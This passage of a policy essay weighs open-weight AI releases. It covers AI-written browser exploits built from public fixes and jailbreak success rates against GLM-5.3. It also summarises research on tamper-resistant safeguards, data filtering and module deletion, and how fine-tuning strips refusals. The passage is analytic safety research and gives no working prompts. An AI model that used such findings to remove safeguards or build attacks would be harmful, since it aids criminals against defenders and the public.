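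Neither of these gains depended on publishing weights. Z.ai's partners did their work before the release, and Anthropic has never released Claude's weights. The results are strong evidence that capable models help defenders, but they support giving selected security teams early access at least as well as they support releasing weights publicly.

Publicly released weights help most when defenders haven't been selected by a company for special access. Hugging Face, for instance, turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help investigate the break-in at its own systems. In October 2026, the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of web pages, had to repair a dangerous flaw quickly. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that its staff used Claude to write fixes for old software and ran other models on their own machines to simulate attacks on the repaired version. Nobody has counted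 such cases, so their value can't be weighed precisely against what attackers gain.

Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone repairs it. jixiaxue 知识库's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's report on the first month, gives figures for open-source software:

| Stage | High-severity or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 1,094 |
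| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired, with a public notice | 65 |

A typical repair took two weeks, so maintainers had not had time to handle the most recent reports, and the number will have risen since. But the figures suggest that the people who review and repair software were already the bottleneck in May. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while maintainers have to deal with all of them. Releasing the weights of stronger models helps both sides find more flaws without adding any maintainers, although models can write some of the repairs.

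### Who acts faster once a fix exists

When the developers of an open-source program fix a flaw, they usually publish the corrected code before most users receive the update. Anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong. In the past, few attackers had the skill to turn that knowledge into an attack in the few days before most users updated.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use Firefox's public security fixes to attack the browser. They gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version came out. It produced a working exploit for each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 per exploit. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The result was a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers tried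 it only in an offline copy of the browser.

This is better evidence of danger than ExploitBench because the target was a complete, current browser with about 200 million users. It also shows the limits of a head start, since Mozilla had searched Firefox with Mythos Preview months before and GLM-5.3 could still break into later versions.

The $1,000 figure understates what an attack requires, however. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including building a realistic environment. They spent about as much on Chrome and failed, which fits the Japanese institute's warning that defeating V8 alone is not the same as defeating a browser. Lambert also points out that finding the exploit is only one step of an attack. A criminal with the Firefox exploit would still have needed to get people to visit the page and then profit from their files.

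Defenders can also keep a fix private until it is ready to ship and then ship it sooner, as Ament and colleagues recommend. They reported another flaw that their most recent attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in the 27 October release. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, but a model that needs less than two days to turn a public fix into an attack can still finish before the update ships. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open weights favour attackers or defenders overall.

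Keeping a software flaw secret offers less protection than it used to. In October, researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Dan Lorenc, whose team later helped test the repair, heard only that something was coming in PHP, but his team found the same flaw that night with a frontier model. The PHP Foundation scheduled the repair for 21 October, but according to Mowshowitz, Amazon reported attacks starting on 17 October.

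The balance therefore probably differs between defenders. Mozilla can search its own code, write a fix and send it to most users within days. A hospital or small business usually can't fix the software it buys, so it has to wait for an update and then install it, sometimes on machines it can't easily restart. A new open model helps attackers move faster against such an organisation straight away, but benefits the organisation only if the software's maintainers use the model well. Cheaper hosting and free security scans help those maintainers, but the organisation still has to install the update.

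### Evidence from real attacks

So far, little public evidence connects open weights with serious attacks. The Japanese institute mentions a report of intruders who ran an open-weight model on a cloud system they had taken over. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described security researchers' fears that GLM-5.2 would make hacking easier for criminals, but also quoted a researcher who thought the AI-made attacks seen up to then were poor. The PHP attacks were real, but Mowshowitz's account does not connect them with an open model, and a closed model helped find the flaw.

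A few weeks before the October disclosures, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as an open model in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that, more than a month after its release, there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He expected existing trends to speed up and cause more security incidents, but he did not expect a collapse. At the end of October he largely stood by this, but said he was nervous and no expert in computer security. Epoch AI reports a similar argument from people who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos. They argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe.

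GPT-5.5 is weak evidence about open weights, because OpenAI kept it behind filters and could ban attackers. GLM-5.3 is a fairer test. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, according to Fasano and colleagues, and the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. If a widely available model of this strength could cripple the internet, signs should have appeared within a month or two. None have, which counts against the most extreme predictions. This is only weak evidence against a gradual rise in crime, because a group may need months to build a model into its methods, and victims may not discover an intrusion until later.

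Attacks with open models are also harder to recognise. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites Anthropic's reports of criminals and spies who directed Claude through much of a break-in. Anthropic could describe these operations because Claude ran on its servers. Had they used a downloaded model, investigators would have had only the traces on the victims' machines, which may not show whether a person or a model typed the commands. Public reports will therefore overstate the share of attacks that involve closed models. Saxe expects the largest change among criminals who could use private agents for many parts of their work at once, from breaking in to spreading through a network.

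The evidence supports a real marginal risk to computer security from GLM-5.3. Several independent testers found that it builds exploits better than earlier open models, and the Firefox experiment showed the improvement on current software as well. It is unknown how much additional crime the model has caused. The gains for defenders are more numerous and better documented, but most came from restricted access to models, which developers can offer without releasing weights.

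### Biology

A software company can repair a flaw in hours and send the fix to millions of machines. Amodei argues that defence against a biological weapon would take years because nothing comparable exists for people. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, developed faster than any before them, first reached people outside trials about 11 months after researchers published the virus's genome, and most of the world waited longer. If an open model gave attackers and vaccine makers the same help, the attackers could still do enormous harm before a vaccine arrived.

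This argument is about what would happen if a model gave substantial help, and it doesn't show that any released model does. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is one of the few serious attempts to find out before a release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as they could make it at dangerous biology and hacking, because they assumed a skilled attacker would do the same, and then compared it with other models.

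The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for high risk. It may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open models, but not substantially. This comparison is close to a direct measurement of marginal risk, and it supported OpenAI's decision to release the weights. But the tests used questions and computer tasks rather than laboratory work. The result is also for a model from August 2025 and can't be carried over to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which are far more capable in general.

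Sceptics reply that knowledge was never the main obstacle. Making a biological weapon takes practical skill, suitable equipment, materials that suppliers may refuse to sell, and many failed attempts that the maker must recognise as failures. A model can describe a procedure but can't carry it out, and it can notice that a sample has gone bad only if someone describes or shows the sample to it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks failed.

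*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this view in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on harmless tasks that stood in for the skills needed to work with viruses. About 5% of those with models completed the core tasks, against about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could explain. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so a modest benefit remains possible. In the March 2026 trial, which took place on a computer, models made novices about four times as accurate. Models that help novices that much on a computer may therefore help them very little in a laboratory.

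The laboratory trial is the sceptics' best evidence, but it used models from mid-2025 and people with little experience. A newer model that can process photographs of an experiment might give more practical help. People with graduate training already have the manual skills the novices lacked, and might need a model only for work outside their specialty. The trial did not test this group, which worries many biosecurity researchers most.

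Defenders also have options besides developing a vaccine quickly. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, and governments can stockpile masks, clean the air in public buildings and monitor sewage for new infections. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, but they take years to build, so they can't be put in place in the few months between the release of a closed model and its open equivalent. The evidence for biology, which comes from knowledge tests, worst-case training and harmless laboratory exercises, doesn't establish a large marginal risk from the models released so far, and there is no known attack that an open model made possible. But in biology a developer can't release a model first and rely on a quick fix, as a browser maker sometimes can.

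## Whether safeguards can last once weights are public

The models released so far may add little biological risk, but a later one could add a lot. Its developer would have to withhold the weights or build in protection that other people can't easily remove. Filters, monitoring and account bans don't provide such protection, because they stay on the provider's servers.

A model's trained refusals remain when its weights are released, but fine-tuning can remove them, because refusal training teaches the model when to withhold an answer and leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Simple techniques usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards even without retraining. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

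Casper and colleagues, who include researchers from Hugging Face, several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, accept that someone with enough data and further training can undo the safeguards in any model, so a developer can only make this slow and expensive. The developer might keep dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist later changes, or confine a dangerous skill to a part of the model that it deletes before release. Tracing altered copies can't prevent misuse, but it may help people find those copies.

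### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model has never read about a subject, an attacker has to teach it the subject instead of just unlocking what it knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program searched every document for terms drawn from papers on risky biology. The strictest filter dropped all documents with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. A less strict version used a small AI classifier late in training to keep some of the harmless documents that the strictest filter would have dropped. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

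The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions about risky biology without answer options, and they did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 weight updates. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those added safeguards but restored none of the filtered knowledge.

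Ten thousand steps still takes little computation. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker could reverse this safeguard for less than $100 if they already had the right text. The text may be harder to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of documents that had cost more than $200,000 to produce, including its test questions. That collection contains only a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

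Maiwald and colleagues also trained models with up to 3 billion weights to predict the structure and behaviour of proteins, and left viral proteins out of the training data. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at viral proteins and about as good at others, and the difference grew with model size. But the missing proteins are easy to find in a public database, and retraining the largest model on them restored its ability to predict viral sequences for $47 to $79 of computing time. The filter also worked unevenly, with most of the loss coming from retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had handled best, while predictions about mutations in the influenza family barely changed.

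Two other experiments in 2026 used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The model filtered by words and phrases scored near chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. It could still learn to refuse medical questions, which matters because a model that knows nothing about a subject might otherwise give confident nonsense.

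Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The results for models with about 1 billion weights were:

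| Safeguard | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering out documents, then "unlearning", which scrambles the finished model's handling of medicine | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering out words and phrases | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering out documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made the model about 20 times as hard to retrain as document filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training text. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, word-level filtering took 13 times as much text to undo as unlearning did. Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of only 1.5, but they used smaller models and different filter settings, so the size of word-level filtering's benefit remains uncertain.

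These token counts can't be compared directly with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, which used larger models and asked them factual questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, a model could match the unfiltered one at predicting medical papers and still do worse on medical questions. The experiments confirm that filtering lasts longer than safeguards added to a finished model, but not that it lasts long. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, in which filtering was ineffective, and suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal.

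### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers would prefer a safeguard they could add to a finished model, because if a filter fails, they may have to repeat the whole training run. Researchers have proposed dozens of these safeguards. Some simulate an attacker's retraining while teaching the model to refuse, so that the refusals survive it. Others disrupt the internal patterns the model uses to produce harmful answers.

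Researchers who design these defences often report that they withstand hostile training on thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred training steps. Designers may test a defence against one kind of attack with fixed settings, while a real attacker can keep trying others.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test, *TamperBench*, to deal with this problem. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had extra defences, and searched for the most effective settings each time. They scored from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly each altered model answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model that tampering has broken is of little use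 to a criminal.

Every model reached a harm score of at least 0.74. In a smaller trial, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, so its size did not protect it. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Two of the defences ruined the Llama models' general knowledge without making them safe. Another cut the average harm score on one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

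The defences did better against an attacker who trained briefly on data that was only 2% harmful. With carefully chosen settings, one defence reduced the harm score of an 8-billion-weight Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could therefore help a business that accidentally fine-tunes on a few bad examples, but they offer little protection against someone who wants a harmful model.

### Keeping a capability in a removable part

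Filtering produces a single model with fixed abilities. Anthropic gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs to discuss advanced virology. If the developer used filtering, it would have to train a second model for the laboratory, which would be far too expensive for frontier models.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method meant to produce both a public version of a model and a version for approved customers from one training run. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both its general weights and its virology module to predict the text. Training always updates the module but updates the general weights only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The developer can then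 delete the module from the version it publishes and keep it in the version for approved customers.

The most realistic test trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the rarely used programming language Lisp. Deleting a module weakened the model in that subject about as much as filtering out the subject's training data would have, and left its general performance almost unchanged. One training run produced the same set of models that would have taken five runs with filtering. Deletion matched filtering in tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

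GRAM may also handle imperfect labels better than filtering does. When Roland and colleagues hid half the subject labels, deleting the modules left the model knowing as much about those subjects as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training. Filtering set it back only to the 85% point, because the unlabelled documents stayed in the training data. Even at the 60% point, though, a model still knows a good deal about those subjects.

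The deleted knowledge also did not return during retraining, but this test used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could recover some of the knowledge. They don't yet know how the method would interact with the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and Anthropic has not used it in a production model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the underlying technique to models with 32 billion weights, but uses it to isolate unwanted behaviour picked up in later training rather than knowledge.

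### Tracing modified copies

If a dangerous version of a model appears online, investigators may want to know which model it came from and who else is hosting it. Developers can help by planting a watermark, either a faint pattern in the weights or an unusual response to a secret prompt. Casper and colleagues report that common changes such as compressing the model, fine-tuning it or merging it with another can make current watermarks undetectable. Labels on a model's output are even weaker. A closed provider can mark generated text or images on its own servers, but Tse and colleagues point out that people who run the weights themselves can remove these marks.

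Other methods can trace a model's origin without a watermark. A fine-tuned model usually inherits most of its parent's weights, so a statistical comparison of two weight files can indicate whether one descends from the other. Researchers have used such comparisons to reconstruct family trees of models. A single comparison takes little compute, but mapping everything on Hugging Face would take millions of them, and the site may receive thousands of new models a day. Current methods also work poorly on models with several parents and on distilled models, which inherit no weights.

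A developer could also publish a cryptographic proof of how it trained a model, for instance to show that it excluded certain data, but producing one for a leading model would currently take prohibitive computing power. Tracing could help a hosting site remove illegal copies or a company enforce its licence, but it can't find a model that someone keeps on a private machine.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

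A model can use a fact it didn't learn in training if the fact is in the prompt or can be found with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested models on each one with and without a summary of the paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well with the summary. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, made them worse at using the summary, but none of the defences worked when the testers also retrained the model.

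A model trained on filtered data is less dangerous if its user must supply the right paper, because someone who can find that paper can also read it. The danger is greater if the model can find and combine papers that a novice would miss. Experts search their own subject better than beginners do, and a model with gaps in its knowledge may also search less well, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models. It is therefore unclear how much filtering would hinder an attacker's agent with web access.

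### Who pays for lasting safeguards

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of the ten most downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned filtering or curating data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing a deliberately altered version of its model, gpt-oss. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. Companies may do more than they report, and Z.ai has since delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, but the survey suggests that lasting safeguards were rare.

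Weak incentives are a bigger obstacle to filtering training data than computing power, since the *Deep Ignorance* filter needed little of it to run. A filter removes some useful documents and may make the model worse at subjects that customers pay for. The developer bears that loss, while the benefit goes to people who might have become victims of an attack. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model without the filter, most of that benefit disappears. Researchers also have weak incentives to work on safeguards, because somebody will eventually break any they invent.

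Others have therefore done most of the work. The non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute ran the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, and the Swiss university EPFL produced DETER. Anthropic, which worked on GRAM and word-level filtering, publishes no weights. GRAM might improve the incentives somewhat, because a developer that deletes a module from the public version can still sell the complete model to approved customers.

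### How much protection there is, by kind of harm

Current methods give almost no lasting protection against harms that need no specialised knowledge, such as abusive messages. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. The failure of safeguards has already done serious harm in image generation, where Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

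Hacking skill is harder to remove from a model than dangerous biology knowledge because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming skill. A programmer needs to understand how a memory error arises to repair it, and an attacker uses the same understanding to exploit it. If a developer removed everything relevant from the training data, the model would probably be poor at programming, and few people would want it. GRAM isolated a cybersecurity module, but that module was trained on research papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted such papers. It didn't show that a developer can remove the ability to write exploits from a strong coding model. For now, a developer worried about hacking has to rely mainly on delaying or withholding the weights.

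Filtering gives the most protection against the misuse of specialised science. It could stop a novice who has a filtered model but lacks the right documents or the skill to retrain it. A funded group with a biologist and a programmer could probably collect the documents and undo much of the filtering, although retraining a very large model takes more equipment and expertise. Nobody has shown how well filtering works on models that large. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many.

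## Whether open weights widen competition or undercut the firms that pay for training

A developer may never earn back what it spends on safeguards, or the much larger sum it spends on training. Supporters of open weights say that releasing them lets more companies compete. Critics reply that many of those competitors depend on work that somebody else paid for. Both can be right, because fierce competition to sell one model may leave little money for training the next.

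### How a release changes the price

Training is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many people use the model. Each task the model runs then adds a small cost, mostly for chips and electricity. Suppose training costs $500 million and each task costs 40 cents to run. A developer that keeps the weights private and charges $1 per task makes 60 cents on each, so it recovers the training cost after about 830 million tasks.

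If the developer publishes the weights, other companies can host the same model and charge 90 cents per task, or 80. These hosts have no training costs to recover, so they can keep cutting until the price barely covers the cost of running the model. At 45 cents, the developer would make 5 cents per task and need 10 billion tasks to recover its costs, while losing many of those tasks to other hosts. The lower price benefits customers at the developer's expense, so the developer has to earn its return some other way.

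Delayed releases slow this fall in price, and licence terms can too. Developers often sell access before they publish the weights, as Moonshot did for 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The American start-up Thinking Machines launched a model on its own paid platform in November 2026 and promised to release the weights later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). RedMonk thinks such delays now have more to do with money than with safety reviews. The licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require large hosts to reach an agreement with the developer, which can ask for a share of their revenue. The price then stays somewhat above the running cost, and users pay for part of the training.

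Hosts also have less reason to undercut each other when chips are scarce. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous levels, which Mozilla records as the first increase in an open model's list price. DeepSeek's models were MIT-licensed, so any host could have kept selling them at the old price if it could afford to. DeepSeek may have been charging less than the service cost to run, or may have had more customers than its machines could serve.

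### What customers pay

In August 2026, open models looked like a bargain. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the scores of leading models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at that time, along with the average cost of completing one of its tasks:

| Model | Weights | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 63 | $2.34 |
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 61 | $0.84 |
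| Kimi K3 | Open | 60 | $0.84 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 60 | $0.68 |

The open-weight GLM-5.3 came within three points of Claude Opus 5 at 29% of the cost. But Grok 4.6, a closed model, scored one point higher than Kimi K3, an open one, and cost the same. A buyer who compared the open models only with Anthropic's would have overestimated how much of the saving came from openness.

Open-weight models were much less of a bargain by the autumn. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, in which tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the score. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leading closed model by 3 points on the old version and by 12 on the new one, where it scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best models whose weights people could already download, scored 32. The gap may have been smaller on the old version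 partly because developers could prepare for public tests, but the new version also gives more weight to difficult scientific work, where open models are weakest.

Scores and costs on the new index can't be compared with those from August, but the closed models on it can be compared with each other. Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task at its highest setting, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27. At its lowest setting, Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 and scored 35, which was higher than GLM-5.3's best score. The cheapest of the ten highest-scoring models, at $0.96, was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, which is also closed.

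*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) updated the comparison on 17 November with a list of the models that no other model beat on both score and cost. Most were from OpenAI, and the rest were from Anthropic and Meta. The list may have included an open model, since Meta publishes some of its models and sells others, but it included none from the Chinese companies that publish the largest open models.

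A closed model that needs less computation can cost customers less than an open model that many hosts sell at cost, even when the closed model's price includes a profit. Competition among hosts can remove their profit, but it can't push the price below the cost of running the model for long. Thinking Machines' new model, for example, writes about 150,000 tokens per task on the index, nearly five times as many as Claude Sonnet 5.5 does at its medium setting, and customers pay for every token.

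Closed companies also undercut their own prices and each other's. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. Open models may have added to the pressure to cut prices, but OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic and Google. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months, or threefold a year. Better chips and more efficient models account for some of that fall, and no one can observe how far prices would have fallen without open weights.

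### Why companies give models away

At a 2025 event, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, argued against publishing weights. RedMonk quotes him as saying, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon published the weights of Ergo a year later. Slightly more than half of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks are open in some way, which suggests that many companies see a reason to open their models.

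Most companies that release open weights do so to support another product, such as Nvidia's chips or Meta's advertising. IBM sells consulting and software to companies that use its small Granite models, and Alibaba and Google can attract customers to their cloud services. RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model", and it works only while the other business gains more than the model costs.

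A company that is behind also gives up less by publishing its weights. Few customers will pay high prices for the fifth-best model, but many will try it if it is free, and some will then rent it from its developer. As the company's models improve, it has more revenue to lose, so it has more reason to close them. Moonshot's stricter licence for K3 and Meta's decision to sell Muse Spark fit this pattern, but Alibaba's decision to open its most capable Qwen model does not.

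Governments have other reasons to pay for training. Some American critics call China's subsidies for open models dumping, the practice of selling abroad below cost to ruin foreign competitors. RedMonk rejects the charge, arguing that it fits open weights no better than open-source software. A smaller country may want a model that a foreign company or government can't switch off. Switzerland's public consortium trained its national model on public supercomputers and didn't need to recover the cost from customers.

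Some useful models would attract no private investment under any rules, so they will be built only if someone funds them for their own sake. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

### Who would pay for the next model

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, argues that open weights discourage investment and lead toward the state providing AI. Investors won't pay for training if they expect companies that host the models to compete away the profit. If people still want better models, the government is the most likely source of the money. The state would then decide which models to build, so people who worry about concentrated power should also worry about open weights.

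The strength of this argument depends on how long open models take to match closed ones. Suppose a closed developer spends $500 million on a model and expects an equally good open one in four months. To recover that money before then, it has to make $125 million a month above its running costs. If the lag were seven months, it would need about $71 million a month. But many customers won't switch on the day an open model catches up, and the developer can reuse much of what it learned in its next model. Still, a shorter lag reduces what a company can earn from being first.

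Investors in the leading closed companies don't seem to have been deterred so far. RedMonk describes Anthropic and OpenAI as aiming for valuations of nearly $1 trillion in the summer when Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 appeared. It adds that they would have to sustain their growth while charging profitable prices instead of subsidising use, and that cheap open models make this harder. If the investors are wrong, the damage Ball predicts could come suddenly.

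The AI researcher Andreas Kirsch points out that the profit moves to the companies that provide computing power. When hosts sell a model at the cost of running it, customers still pay for the chips, data centres and electricity, and whoever owns the scarcest of these can charge the most. This weakens Ball's conclusion somewhat, since chip and cloud companies have their own reasons to pay for training, as Nvidia does with Nemotron. But it also weakens the claim that open weights spread economic power, because even if customers can choose among ten hosts, all ten may rent or buy their chips from the same few suppliers.

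Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cites the history of Linux in reply to Ball. The operating system has been free for more than three decades, and governments did not have to take over its development. Companies such as IBM, Intel and Red Hat pay programmers to improve it because they sell computers, chips or support that depend on it. Each company pays for only part of the work but can use all of it.

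Artzi, who works for Google DeepMind but writes as a Cornell professor, explains why the comparison with open-source software may fail. Such software depends mainly on labour, which programmers can volunteer. Training a model also takes large amounts of hardware and energy, which volunteer labour doesn't pay for. The work is also harder to divide. Programmers can each repair a different part of Linux, and the repairs add up to a better system. But if a thousand people each fine-tune a copy of Qwen, they produce a thousand variants, and nobody has a reliable way to combine them into a much stronger model.

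Linux shows that free distribution and private investment can coexist when enough companies profit from related products or services, as Nvidia, Amazon and Alibaba do today. But these companies choose how much to spend and when to stop, and no open model has yet led the field overall for long enough to show whether such sponsors would pay for frontier models on their own. Their money will probably keep good open models available, but it is much less certain that anyone would fund the best possible model if every developer had to publish its weights.

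### How distillation works

Keeping the weights private doesn't fully protect a developer's investment, because competitors can learn from a model's answers. In distillation, a company sends a stronger model, the teacher, a large number of prompts and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to write the same text. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training reduces this quantity:

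loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. An API usually returns only the text, but a company that has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probabilities of all the tokens the teacher might have chosen, so the student learns more from each example.

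Distillation saves money because the student model learns from solutions the teacher model can already produce. A student learning to repair software by trial and error may fail hundreds of times before it finds a solution worth learning from, whereas a teacher's answer gives it one immediately. The answers are also cheap. Thirty million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $1.2 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's list price of $40 per million output tokens. Answers ten times as long would cost $12 million, still a small fraction of what it costs to train a leading model.

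Most distillation is uncontroversial. Anthropic, for example, distils its small Haiku models from Opus, according to RedMonk. The July open letter distinguishes this ordinary use from unlawful extraction.

It is often legally unclear when a company may train a model on a competitor's outputs. Copyright may not protect those outputs, so companies usually complain that a competitor broke their terms of service, which often forbid customers from using outputs to train a rival model. The same training method can therefore be routine for one company and a breach of contract for another, depending on whose model the company copies and how it got access.

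### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and its ban on access from certain regions.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, telling American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, the number of exchanges attributed to Alibaba had risen to 151 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. The radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported that Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven laboratories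 based in China.

The September accusations also concerned the Chinese companies' own customers. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed users' conversations into Claude and trained on its replies. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) adds the claim that companies passed off Claude's replies as their own. If they did, some customers were rating Claude's work while believing it came from a Chinese model, and the published weights would not perform as well as the paid service.

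Alibaba did not respond when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked for comment on the June accusation. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". His response addresses distillation in general but not the fake accounts.

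Michael Kratsios, who made the White House's accusation about Kimi K3 and Claude Fable, also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models. Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

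Xia is right that Moonshot can't have built K3 mainly from Fable's answers in two weeks. But a developer could add a short final round of training in that time, and the dates don't rule out training on earlier Claude models. Anthropic had accused Moonshot of copying those models five months before. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found only one distillation case that involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and the others involved less capable Anthropic models.

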